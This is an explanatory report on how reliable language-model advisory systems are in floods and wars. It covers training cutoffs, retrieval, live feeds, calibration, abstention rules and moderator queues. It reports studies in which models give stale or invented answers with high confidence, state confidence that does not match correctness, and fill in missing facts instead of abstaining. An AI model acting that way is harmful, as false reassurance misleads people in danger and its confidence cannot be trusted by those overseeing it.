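# The reliability of pre-trained AI advice in disasters and armed conflict

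## What AI advisory systems in crises are and where their information comes from

An AI advisory system for disasters and wars is software that takes a question in ordinary language and returns advice on what to do. Most now use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible text. People reach these systems through a messaging app, a voice assistant or an agency's website.

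Suppose a family in a valley has packed the car because the river is rising, and one of them asks an AI system, "Is the river road to the Northfield School shelter open?" This is an ordinary question, but a good answer depends on facts that may be only twenty minutes old. Whether the system has access to those facts depends on how its developers built it.

Humanitarian organisations used chatbots well before they had language models. *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a report for the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), traces their spread to the mid-2010s. Most of the bots it covers followed a fixed script or responded to preset keywords. Such a bot would have answered the family's question with a menu or an error message, which is frustrating but would not have falsely told them that a road was open. A language model composes a new answer each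 time, and the answer is just as fluent when it isn't based on current information.

### The model and its cutoff

Developers train language models in stages. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, describes pre-training on large datasets, which gives the model its command of language, followed by post-training, which shapes it into an assistant. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. *SoftModel* (2026), a paper that proposes an alternative, describes the usual practice as "weights updated in training, then held constant in service". A pre-trained model is one whose parameters were set in training and do not change while it answers.

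A model's training data include nothing about events after a date called the training cutoff. OpenAI's page on its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for a model released on September 1, so the model was already about two months behind at release. The gap widens for as long as the model stays in use. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, ran a storm-preparedness assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in October 2026. That was fourteen months after the model's cutoff of August 2025, which is listed in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* The stated date is also only a rough guide. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff, which the developer announces, from the effective cutoff, the point at which the model's knowledge of a particular source ends.

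A pre-trained model does not learn about a flood by answering thousands of people during it. If a driver types that the river road is under water, the model can use that report for the rest of the driver's conversation, because it is part of the text the model is working from. The report does not change the model's weights, so other users' conversations start without it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains why organisations seldom update a model in service: new training needs expensive infrastructure, it can damage what the model could already do (known as catastrophic forgetting), and every update requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. A flood can begin and end before an update is ready.

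An old cutoff matters more when the answer doesn't show it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can blend outdated facts with general knowledge and give no sign of having done so. For example, its training data might include a news story about an earlier flood in which Northfield School took people in and the river road stayed dry. If the model then answered "Yes, take the river road", it would be giving advice that was correct in that flood but no longer is.

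### Four designs

The simplest design is a model alone, which answers using only its training and the conversation. That can be enough for advice that changes slowly, such as what to pack or why not to drive into moving water. If someone asks whether a road is open, the best it can do is abstain, which means declining to answer because it may be wrong, and refer them to someone who can check.

Builders can add retrieval, in which software looks up documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model to answer from. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* sets out the steps for the chatbot of Signpost, a service of the International Rescue Committee that gives local information to people in crises. The software turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of stored articles and service listings. A common measure of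 closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert},$$

where *q* is the question's vector and *d* the document's; the value approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction. The software copies the closest passages, attaches them to the question with a set of standing instructions, and sends the bundle to the model, which writes the answer.

That formula doesn't include dates. A detailed page about the river road from last spring can score higher than a terse closure notice from this morning, unless the builders also sort by age or delete old pages. The system also can't retrieve a closure notice that no one has written yet. A system with retrieval is only as current as the last edit to its documents, and this includes official bots such as the one described in CalMatters' *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot* (2025), which answers from the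 websites of California's state firefighting agency.

Web search is a form of retrieval that draws on documents nobody has curated for the purpose. OpenAI lists it as a separate tool that developers can attach to GPT-6 Astra, so two apps built on the same model may differ in whether they search. Even when search is available, Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model may not use it because it fails to detect that a question depends on the date, or the search may return incomplete information.

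A live feed is a machine-readable source of current facts, such as official weather alerts, that the system checks when asked. For example, Fadurudeen's assistant, Stormwise, converts a place name to coordinates, then fetches current conditions from a weather service and active alerts from the US National Weather Service. It passes the model each alert's headline, severity, urgency and affected area, but not the full text or the official instructions. The model returns its main concern, a severity level and a list of steps to take. If a place is outside the alert service's coverage, the software marks it as unsupported, because an empty list would suggest that there were no alerts. Fadurudeen's general rule is that a system should state whether it found no alerts or did not check for them.

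This design is a large improvement for the family, but it leaves out some information they need. The feed can carry a flood warning issued for their area minutes ago. It does not report whether the river road is open, because a weather alert covers an area and a different authority decides on road closures. That authority may not publish closures in a form that software can read. A live feed keeps the system current on what the feed covers, but the model can still fill in the rest from old training data.

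In the remaining design, human review, a person checks each answer the model drafts before the user sees it. Signpost calls a bot that proposes replies to staff "suggestive" and one that sends its own replies "generative". The International Rescue Committee required human review in its early pilots before sharing any response. Unlike any of the software, a reviewer can telephone the school. But a reviewer who has only the same old article to check against will approve the same stale answer. Review also takes time. The International Rescue Committee describes Signpost's message channels as giving reliable answers in less than 24 hours, which suits a question about an asylum claim far better than one about road conditions.

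Real systems mix these parts. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes Climate RADAR, which combines current hazard data with a language model. The output then goes through guardrails, which are separate checks that block or flag inputs or outputs that break a stated policy. When confidence falls below a threshold, the system sends the case and the data behind it to a municipal operator. This is called escalation, which means passing a question or case from the system to a person with the authority and knowledge to deal with it. Unlike in human review, a person sees only the cases the software selects, so a confident wrong answer about the road can be sent without anyone checking it. A guardrail may not catch the error either, because a polite, well-sourced answer can follow every rule on tone and safety and still send the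 family towards the water.

All of these arrangements need a separate, human-run fallback that still works when the AI system is wrong, overloaded, switched off or unreachable. A staffed telephone line is one example, but it depends on a working telephone network.

### Forecasting models

Some advice reaches the family through an agency that has consulted a different kind of model. A forecasting model takes in measurements, such as rainfall and river levels, and estimates what will happen next. Its parameters are usually fixed too, but it uses new measurements each time it runs, so an old training date is a less immediate problem. It is vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. If the river is rising faster than it ever has in the records, the model has no example of what follows.

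Climate RADAR turns such estimates into a risk score for region *i* at time *t*:

$$R_{i,t} = \alpha H_{i,t} + \beta E_{i,t} + \gamma V_{i,t} + \delta S_{i,t}$$

Here *H* stands for the hazard, *E* for how many people and assets are in its path, *V* for how vulnerable they are, and *S* for signals of people's behavior. The Greek letters are weights that Lim estimates partly from past disasters. When the score crosses a threshold, it triggers an action such as an evacuation message. An agency that acts on a score like this needs the system to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a flood should follow about 70 percent of the forecasts that give a 70 percent chance of flooding.

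### Who asks

The family are what aid agencies call affected people, those living through the disaster or conflict. Their questions are local and personal. The Public's Radio carried a story about a woman in Tehran who asked ChatGPT during the 2025 war whether her building would be a target and which room was safest. Others ask about matters that last for months, such as free legal advice or a delayed asylum application, where a week-old answer may still be good enough.

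Aid workers mostly ask on behalf of someone else or about their own organisation's rules. Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)* gives the example of staff looking for a particular policy or a document on how to provide cash assistance. A trained person therefore sees a wrong answer before it reaches anyone else and has a chance to notice the error.

Emergency managers, who run local disaster responses, want to know where the danger is heading and how to tell the public. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias, a county official in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where high winds might strike the coast, then published the inaccurate result. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe many use it anyway. A manager's mistake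 can reach a whole county, and residents may never learn that a chatbot contributed to it.

### Why the facts will not hold still

Conditions are volatile when the facts that determine the right action change within hours or days. In a flood or fire, the hazard moves and other conditions change as a result. Police close roads, shelters fill up, and clinics run out of fuel and send patients elsewhere. Each change can make a previously true statement false, even though no one made a mistake.

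In war, people also change the facts on purpose. A safe route can become dangerous when a front line shifts. *Displaced Before the Strike* (Sleiman, 2026) describes how families in Lebanon left home, often in small and repeated movements, because an evacuation warning had appeared on their phones. If the valley had been at war, asking whether the road was open would also have meant asking who controlled it, and the people with the best information might have had reasons to withhold it.

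Networks also fail. Iran was without internet for hours a day during the 2025 war, and the woman in Tehran could at times reach ChatGPT when she could not reach Google or other search engines. A chatbot can therefore remain available after a user has lost access to the sources they would check it against. A system that depends on a live feed has a similar weakness if it keeps running after the feed drops out.

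Deliberate falsehoods are also a particular hazard for systems that search the open web. In the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a bombed airport drew almost 7 million views, according to The Public's Radio. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* recounts claims after the 2023 Maui wildfires that the federal disaster agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. Someone who believed this might well have gone without help. A false post can be newer than the official page, so a retrieval system cannot solve the problem of outdated documents simply by preferring recent ones.

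### Two ways to be wrong

False reassurance means telling someone that there is no alert or threat when there is one. Fadurudeen distinguishes explicit false reassurance, which denies that an alert exists, from implicit false reassurance, which denies the hazard or describes calm conditions while an alert is active. "There are no flood warnings for your area" is explicit. "Conditions look quiet this evening, so drive carefully" is implicit, and someone could take just as much comfort from it even though it never mentions warnings. An honest statement that the system cannot see live alerts is not false reassurance, as long as it adds nothing soothing.

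A false alarm is the opposite error, telling someone there is a threat when there is none. The number of false alarms a test finds depends on the severity level at which it starts counting them. Fadurudeen counts any level above "none" on a day without alerts, and separately applies a stricter standard that starts at "moderate".

False reassurance leads people to delay, and in a flood the delay may cut off their escape route. False alarms can make people evacuate unnecessarily. Grist cites a US Department of Homeland Security study of a 2017 flood in California, in which an inaccurate map on Twitter set off an unnecessary mass evacuation. False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings, though Fadurudeen notes that the social science on this is mixed.

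For this reason, a designer cannot make a system safe by having it err towards caution in every case. Lim sets Climate RADAR's thresholds so that a missed danger weighs more than a needless warning, which is sensible when deciding whether to warn a town. But a needless warning can endanger the family, who may stay in a house that is about to flood if the system wrongly reports that the river road is closed.

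### The kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence about these systems, but none shows how often families like this one get bad advice. Theory can explain why fixed advice becomes less reliable over time and when it is worth waiting for a person to answer a question, given assumptions about the consequences of errors and delays and how fast conditions change. It can't provide an error rate for any actual product.

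Controlled tests measure error rates by asking a system questions with known answers and changing one thing at a time. Fadurudeen, for example, replays the same recorded cases with and without the alerts. The error rates apply only to the models, prompts and hazards tested, and Fadurudeen collected alerts in late October, when there were almost no tornado or heat warnings. Tests of forecasting models can measure how accuracy falls on events unlike the training data, if the records include such events. Experiments with volunteers can show whether wording or language changes what people choose to do, but the volunteers are usually not in a real emergency.

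Reports of failures in actual disasters and wars show that a type of failure can happen, and sometimes how. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the families who got a correct answer, and many who got a wrong one never find out. Field trials follow real users over time, but usually in services with unusually attentive staff, and the operator often does the measuring. Surveys reach more people, but record what they remember or are willing to report. Policies and contracts show what an agency has promised to do about updating and human help, but not whether it keeps those promises during a disaster.

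## Theory: why fixed advice goes out of date and when a system should pass a question to a person

The worked examples below use illustrative rates, costs and probabilities, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Any figure from an actual test appears with the name of the study.

### What can change

The river road to the Northfield School shelter was open at noon, and the police closed it at two o'clock. The family's question is still the same, but the correct answer has reversed because the facts changed. Statisticians call this conditional shift, because the right output for a given input is now different.

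The mix of questions can change too. In a quiet month, people mostly ask an aid agency's chatbot what to pack or how to renew a document. On the night of a flood they ask about roads and shelters. The statistical name for this is covariate shift. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses a term from software engineering, the operational profile, for how often each kind of demand comes up in use. In simplified form, the chance that the next question gets a bad answer is

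$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$$

where *P(x)* is the share of questions of kind *x* and *e(x)* is the system's error rate on them. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of packing questions wrong and 30% of road questions. If roads make up 5% of the questions, it fails 3.4% of the time. If they make up 70%, it fails 21.6% of the time, although neither the chatbot nor the roads have changed. An agency that tested the chatbot in the quiet month would have an accurate number that was no use on the night.

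Zhao also cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults were of a kind that surfaces, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Similarly, a wrong entry about a back road in a chatbot's documents can be harmless until the main road floods and people start asking about the back road.

The hardest change to spot is a change in which action is right. At six in the evening there are a few inches of water on the river road and the family's house is dry, so they should stay. At nine the road is unchanged, but the river has reached the doorstep, and staying is now worse than a risky drive. The family asked about the road, so an assistant that checks it again will find nothing new and may repeat its advice to stay.

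These changes need different repairs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, treats the types of shift as separate hypotheses for this reason. If only the mix of questions has changed, developers can reweight their old test results to match the new mix, as the calculation above did, but only if the old tests included road questions. If the facts have changed, the old answer key is wrong and someone has to find out about the road. If the right action has changed, new facts about the road aren't enough, and the system has to ask about the house.

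Sometimes the correct answer isn't among the options the builders thought of. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes such "emerging classes" in its tests of language models that choose from a fixed list. In a war, a road may be open only to military convoys, or only to people with a permit from whoever holds the checkpoint. Software that sorts roads only into open and closed can't record either case.

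A system given new information may still give outdated advice. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Responsiveness Verification* that a model can be accurate on the inputs it is given and still fail to change its output correctly when those inputs change. A builder who adds a feed of closures therefore has to test whether a new closure changes the advice.

### How quickly a fact goes stale

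*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact as something that stays constant for a while and then changes to a new value on a definite date. A model's copy of the fact is stale if the value at the model's training cutoff differs from the value now. The paper's facts are about people and companies, such as who governs a state or coaches a football team, but the status of a road that is open and then closed changes in the same way.

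To turn this into a probability, suppose that in any short interval Δ the chance of a jump is *r*Δ, however long the current value has already lasted. Let *S(a)* be the probability that a fact still holds at age *a*, meaning *a* hours or days after someone checked it. Each short interval removes the fraction *r*Δ of that probability:

$$S(a+\Delta) = S(a)\,(1 - r\Delta)$$

As the interval shrinks, this becomes the equation for exponential decay, with the solution

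$$S(a) = e^{-ra}$$

The fact lasts 1/*r* on average. If a road's status lasts 12 hours on average, then *r* is 1/12 per hour, and a check made six hours ago still holds with probability *e*^(−0.5), or 0.61. To keep that probability above 95%, someone must check the road every −12 × ln(0.95) hours, or about every 37 minutes.

| Fact (illustration) | Average duration | Time since check | Chance it still holds | Longest gap between checks for 95% |
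|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of a road | 12 hours | 6 hours | 0.61 | 37 minutes |
| A legal procedure | 1 year | 30 days | 0.92 | 19 days |

As a rule of thumb, 95% reliability requires checking a fact at intervals of about one-twentieth of the average time it stays true. Weekly editing is more than enough for the legal procedure but far too infrequent for the road, even though both may be in the same collection of documents.

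The formula also applies to the model itself. Fadurudeen's storm assistant ran on a model fourteen months past its training cutoff. By then, even the legal procedure would have only a 0.31 probability of still being valid. What the model learned about the status of a particular road would be useless, except that the road exists and is usually open.

The road has to be open when the family reaches it, so the age of their information includes the driving time. If they need 40 minutes to get to the low stretch, the chance that even a check made as they leave is still correct will have fallen below 95% by the time they arrive. No schedule of checks can fix that, so the family needs a route with a place to turn round or an alert that can reach them on the way.

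Their plan also depends on the school having room. If the road's status lasts 12 hours on average, the school's lasts 24, and the two change independently, their rates of change add together. Six hours after the last check, the probability that both facts still hold is 0.47. An assistant can therefore give advice that is probably wrong even when each entry it relies on is probably right.

The formula can underestimate the chance that an old report is still correct, because it counts only cases where nothing has changed since the check. A road that closed at two may have reopened by five, though too late to help someone who set out at three. If the road closes and reopens at the same rate, once every 12 hours on average, a six-hour-old report that it is open is correct with probability 0.68 instead of 0.61.

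The weakest assumption is that the rate of change is constant, because changes in a crisis come in bursts. A road might change status once a month in ordinary weather and every two hours during a flood, with five days of flood in the year. That makes 72 changes a year, or about one every five days. With this yearly average, the formula gives a probability of 0.95 that a six-hour-old check still holds. During the flood, the true probability is 0.05. The estimate is close enough on ordinary days but far too high during the flood, when people's lives depend on it.

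The general form of the formula allows the rate to vary with time:

$$S = \exp\left(-\int r(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral runs from when an entry is checked to when it is used, so how often entries are checked should depend on the state of the hazard. A flood warning should at once shorten the permitted age of every road entry in the valley. If a road's status changes every two hours on average, its entry needs checking about every six minutes to be 95% reliable.

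Bursts also break the assumption that facts change independently. One flood crest can close three roads and fill the school within the hour, so several answers become wrong at about the same time. Other changes follow a timetable. If a ceasefire ends at six in the morning, the statement that the crossing is quiet is good until six and may be worthless a minute later, rather than becoming gradually less reliable overnight. A system that stores an expiry time with each such fact will do better than one that uses any formula based on averages.

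Elbadry and colleagues chose their facts partly because Wikidata, an open database, records the day each one changed. A humanitarian service could replace these invented rates with real ones by keeping a similar log of when roads, clinics and shelters changed status.

### Why confidence is a weak warning

Out-of-date information would matter much less if it always lowered a system's confidence, because the system could then answer only when its confidence was high. Developers can check that confidence matches accuracy, but only on data they already have.

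Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether good calibration survives a change in the data. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and online advertisements, then moved the test data away from the training data. For two of the image collections they used 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. One of their measures, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

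$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

Here *B*ₛ is a group of predictions with similar confidence and *N* is the total number of predictions. If a system is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.30.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all the confidences with a single number fitted on held-out data, worked well on undistorted images, but its error rose sharply as the distortion grew. On the advertising data, the corrected model scored worse under shift than the uncorrected one. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best overall, but every method's confidence estimates got worse as the shift increased.

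Those were classifiers from 2019, and the result may not carry over to a chatbot. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on two small models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. For each method they set a threshold meant to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share it caught was from that target. When they set the threshold using the same kind of trivia questions as the test, most methods came within five percentage points on Llama. When they used other material, such as maths problems, most methods missed by more than ten points in at least one setting. Asking the model how confident it was did badly throughout. On Llama it missed by 17 points even when the threshold came from the same kind of trivia, and by 28 when it came from maths.

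They also found that an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made several of the uncertainty measures less informative. This should worry anyone building a crisis assistant, because designers want emergency advice to sound clear and direct.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, hallucinated (invented) answers had the highest confidence, averaging 0.837 before the models reasoned and 0.758 after. Confidence was lower when the models failed at reasoning, so it gives some warning of that kind of mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The task was narrow, guessing an author's age, so the result is weak evidence about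 flood advice. Part of the cause may be the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are significantly worse calibrated after post-training and attributes the difference to it.

None of these tests isolates stale answers, the error that matters most here, but Elbadry and colleagues did. They put 3,511 questions to six open models of modest size and tested whether a range of confidence measures could separate facts that had changed since training from facts that hadn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measures averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. A screen based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, accepted 55% of the stale answers. About 31% of them came with more confidence than the typical correct answer.

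Their explanation is that the model correctly recalls a stale answer from its training data, and its confidence reflects how strongly it recalls that answer. That strength is unrelated to whether the police closed the road this afternoon.

In the same study, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity picked out the changed facts, scoring between 0.83 and 0.95. But an agency that rents a model through a commercial service usually can't see that activity. A classifier of this kind also can't detect a particular road closure that happened after the training cutoff. At best, it might flag road status as the kind of fact that goes out of date, which a system could treat as a reason to look up the answer.

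*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain when they should. On questions whose correct answer had changed since the model's cutoff, models that were more accurate overall tended to be worse at abstaining. Across all categories of question, models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, and often filled in missing information themselves. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models, but the warning that more accurate models can be worse at abstaining should stay relevant for longer.

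Some evidence points the other way. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method whose calibration error was 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* likewise found only small changes when researchers translated the questions. But a maths problem has the same answer in every language, so these results show that confidence can stay reliable when people ask differently, not that it stays reliable when the facts change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) deliberately leaves out claims whose truth changes over time.

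A system can monitor its whole stream of answers instead of relying on the confidence of each one. Saeed and colleagues compare the frequencies of the last 50 answers with the usual ones and raise an alarm if the pattern looks different. In their tests, this caught 95 to 99% of the shifts in the proportions of correct answers, which detectors based on confidence missed. However, the method works only if the model's answers change. If a chatbot keeps answering that the river road is open after the road floods, its stream of answers will look normal. Detecting that error requires a signal from outside the model, such as a flood warning or users reporting that the answer was wrong.

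### When to answer and when to hand over

The basic rule for abstention goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. If declining to answer carries a fixed penalty *c*, on a scale where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, then a system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for declining vary from case to case. A crisis service needs this because an hour's delay may be a nuisance for one person and fatal for another.

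To apply it, let *p* be the chance that the system's answer is wrong and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. Escalation costs *h* for the person's time plus *w* for each hour that the user waits, and the expected wait is *T* hours. The system should answer only if

$$pL < h + wT, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{h + wT}{L}.$$

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100, handling by a person a loss of 2, and each hour of waiting a loss of 10. With a half-hour wait, the loss from escalation is 2 + 5 = 7, so the system should answer only if its chance of error is below 7%. If a longer queue raises the wait to two hours, the loss from escalation is 2 + 20 = 22 and the threshold rises to 22%, even though the model and the question are the same.

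This assumes that the person is always right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, drop that assumption. In their simplest case, where handing over costs nothing extra, a system should defer when its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. They also allow an extra charge for each referral. If the person is wrong with probability *q*, the example becomes

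$$p < q + \frac{h + wT}{L}$$

and with *q* at 5%, the half-hour threshold moves from 7% to 12%. For a moderator working from the same stale page as the model, *q* is high.

Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information the model lacks, such as a moderator who has phoned the school. They also show that building the best possible model first and deciding what to refer afterwards can be a mistake. A model with limited capacity may do better to specialise in the cases where the expert is weak and leave the rest to the expert. A chatbot for the valley might concentrate on explaining aid forms in a dozen languages and pass every question about a road to a person, even when its confidence is high.

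Together, the rule and the staleness formula give the maximum age of a check that the system can answer from. For the road whose status lasts 12 hours on average, if staleness is the only source of error, that maximum is 52 minutes with a 7% threshold and three hours with a 22% threshold.

Some mistakes can do more harm than others. Suppose a false "open" does 100 units of harm and a false "closed" does 20. With a half-hour wait, the system should send an "open" only if the chance of error is below 7%, but could send a "closed" with a chance of error up to 35%. Those numbers suit a family with a dry house. Once the house is flooding, a false "closed" may do more harm than a false "open". This is again a change in the right action, but here it appears as a change in the value of *L*.

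Chow's rule requires the true chance of error, but a system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different kinds of answer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives the same warning. For facts that change quickly, the estimate should also account for the age of the information, because a system's confidence may barely reflect how old that information is.

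The other weakness is that the harm from waiting rarely grows at a constant rate. If the road will be under water at nine, a reply that would be very useful at half past eight is useless by half past nine. A better version would compare the expected wait with the time the user has left to act. When a reply can't arrive in time, the service should tell the user immediately that escalation is no longer an option.

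### What happens in a surge

This section has so far treated the wait for a person as fixed. In a real service, the wait depends on how many questions the system refers, but the standard theory leaves this out. Mozannar and Sontag's extra penalty for referring a question depends on the question, but not on how many people are already waiting.

Take one moderator who clears an average of μ cases an hour while referrals arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, and assume that handling times also vary at random. In a stable queue, the number of cases must go up from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it comes back down. If *P*ₙ is the share of the time with *n* cases present, then

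$$\lambda P_n = \mu P_{n+1}.$$

Working through all values of *n* gives an average of λ/(μ − λ) cases present. Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from referral to answer, including the handling:

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

A moderator who can handle 10 cases an hour and receives 8 has an average of 4 cases on hand, and each takes an average of half an hour, including the wait. If 9.5 cases arrive an hour, an increase of less than a fifth, the average rises to 19 cases on hand and the delay quadruples to two hours. At 30 an hour the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 20 cases every hour. After three hours, 60 cases are waiting and a new one faces a delay of about six hours.

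| Referrals an hour (illustration) | Time to an answer | Highest acceptable chance of error | Oldest usable check of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 7% | 52 minutes |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 22% | 3 hours |
| 30, after three hours | about 6 hours, and rising | 62% | over 11 hours |

By the last row, following the rule means sending answers that are more likely wrong than right. The flood that fills the queue also closes roads and changes what people ask, so the model's errors rise with demand, at the same time as the standard for sending an answer drops.

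Sending a doubtful answer may be better than leaving someone to wait six hours in a flooding house, but this reasoning depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of error. Suppose the system's confidence implies a 10% chance of error and the true chance is 40%. With a half-hour queue, the 10% estimate is above the 7% threshold, so the question goes to the moderator anyway and the poor estimate does no harm. With a two-hour queue, the system sends its answer, at an expected loss of 40, when passing the question to the moderator would have meant a loss of 22. Poor calibration can therefore go unnoticed for months while demand is low, until a surge lengthens the queue.

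A system that raises its threshold as the wait grows will refer fewer questions, which can stabilize the queue but doesn't make the service safe. If 30 doubtful questions arrive each hour, with chances of error spread evenly from zero to 60%, the threshold rises until referrals fall just below the number the moderator can clear. It settles at about 40%, with a wait of nearly four hours. The system answers the other 20 questions itself and gets about four of them wrong every hour.

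The rule also counts only the referred person's wait, although every referral delays the people behind it. At 8 referrals an hour, one more adds about two and a half hours of waiting in total, only half an hour of which falls on the person referred. At 9.5 an hour, one more adds about 40 hours. The example counts each hour of waiting as 10, so this delay counts as 400, four times as much as an error that is certain to happen. A service that counted everyone's time would therefore refer even fewer cases when it was busy, but no threshold can make up for too little capacity to handle referrals.

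### Reserve staff, triage and a cautious default

Adding staff shortens delays more than proportionally. If a second moderator shares the queue at 9.5 referrals an hour, the average time falls from two hours to under eight minutes. At 30 an hour, three moderators can't keep up in the long run, because they have no slack to clear the backlog that forms when referrals happen to arrive in bunches. Four moderators bring the average down to about nine minutes. The improvement comes from spare capacity, which looks wasteful in a quiet month and is the first thing to go when budgets are cut.

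Reserves also have to arrive early. If they log on three hours into the surge, 60 people are already waiting, and four moderators can reduce that backlog by only 10 cases an hour. Clearing it takes another six hours, by which time the flood may be over. The flood warning should therefore trigger the call to reserves, before a queue forms. It helps if they live outside the valley, since moderators there may be evacuating too.

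Triage means taking the most urgent cases first. If 6 of the 30 referrals an hour are urgent and the moderator always takes those first, they get an answer in about 15 minutes on average. The moderator then has time for only four of the other 24, so most of them never get a reply. That may be the right choice, but the service ought to tell people that their questions may go unanswered. If the model picks the urgent cases, the same shift that makes its answers wrong can also make its sorting wrong. For example, "Is the river road open?" looks like a routine traffic question in almost any data from before the flood, so the model may not mark it as urgent.

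A better way to sort questions about shared facts is to group them. If forty people ask about the river road, one phone call can answer them all. If each check takes six minutes and a road's status lasts 12 hours on average, a moderator who only checks roads could keep information on about six of them 95% reliable, however many people ask. The moderator would then be keeping shared facts up to date instead of answering escalated questions one by one. But if a road's status lasts only two hours on average, checking that road alone takes the moderator's whole shift. Grouping also doesn't help people with individual problems, such as someone whose insulin has run out or whose name is on a list at the checkpoint.

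A cautious default message is the simplest reply to produce, but also the easiest to get wrong. Saeed and colleagues built a version of the idea into their system, which switches to the stricter of two thresholds after an alarm or when an input resembles nothing familiar. A detected shift can therefore only make the model more careful. They could offer no guarantee for kinds of shift that the system hadn't met before. With thresholds certified in this way and a target of 10% errors among the questions answered, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests using a learned risk score, compared with 5 to 15 using the model's own top probability. The models were small and chose from fixed lists of options. A stricter threshold on its own would also make the surge worse, since the questions the system declines must be handled elsewhere.

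Suppose, then, that a declined question gets an immediate message instead of a place in the queue: the assistant cannot see current road conditions, here is the number of the county road line, and nobody should drive into moving water. Let the average cost of leaving someone with that message be *d*. The system now has three options and should choose the cheapest:

$$\min\,(\,pL,\;\; h + wT,\;\; d\,)$$

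If *d* is 15, the system never sends an answer with more than a 15% chance of error, however long the queue gets. The default limits how far the standard can fall, which extra staff and triage cannot do once demand exceeds what they can handle.

The ceiling's usefulness depends on the message. If the road line goes to the same exhausted moderator, people will still be waiting for that moderator. If the telephone network is down, *d* may be far above 15, and a doubtful answer could be better. The message must also be cautious about what the system claims to know, but it should not recommend an action just because it sounds careful. A family told to "stay where you are" can drown in a flood, and one told to "leave now" can walk into shelling. The message should include advice that changes slowly (*r* close to zero), such as keeping out of moving water.

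A default message triggered by a drop in the model's confidence may never appear, because a model can stay confident when changed conditions make it wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found this problem in systems that abstain when unsure, and recommends adding a separate way to detect such changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial models, which interpret images of the Earth's surface. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images. As cloud, blur and other distortions grew more severe, the benefit fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it reduced accuracy. Showing the message when an official flood warning is issued, and keeping it on until a person has checked the road, avoids relying on the model.

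## Controlled tests of language models on current alerts, outdated information and emergencies

A flood warning must reach the software to trigger a cautious message, and that message doesn't help if the rest of the answer contradicts it. Controlled tests can measure how often each failure occurs.

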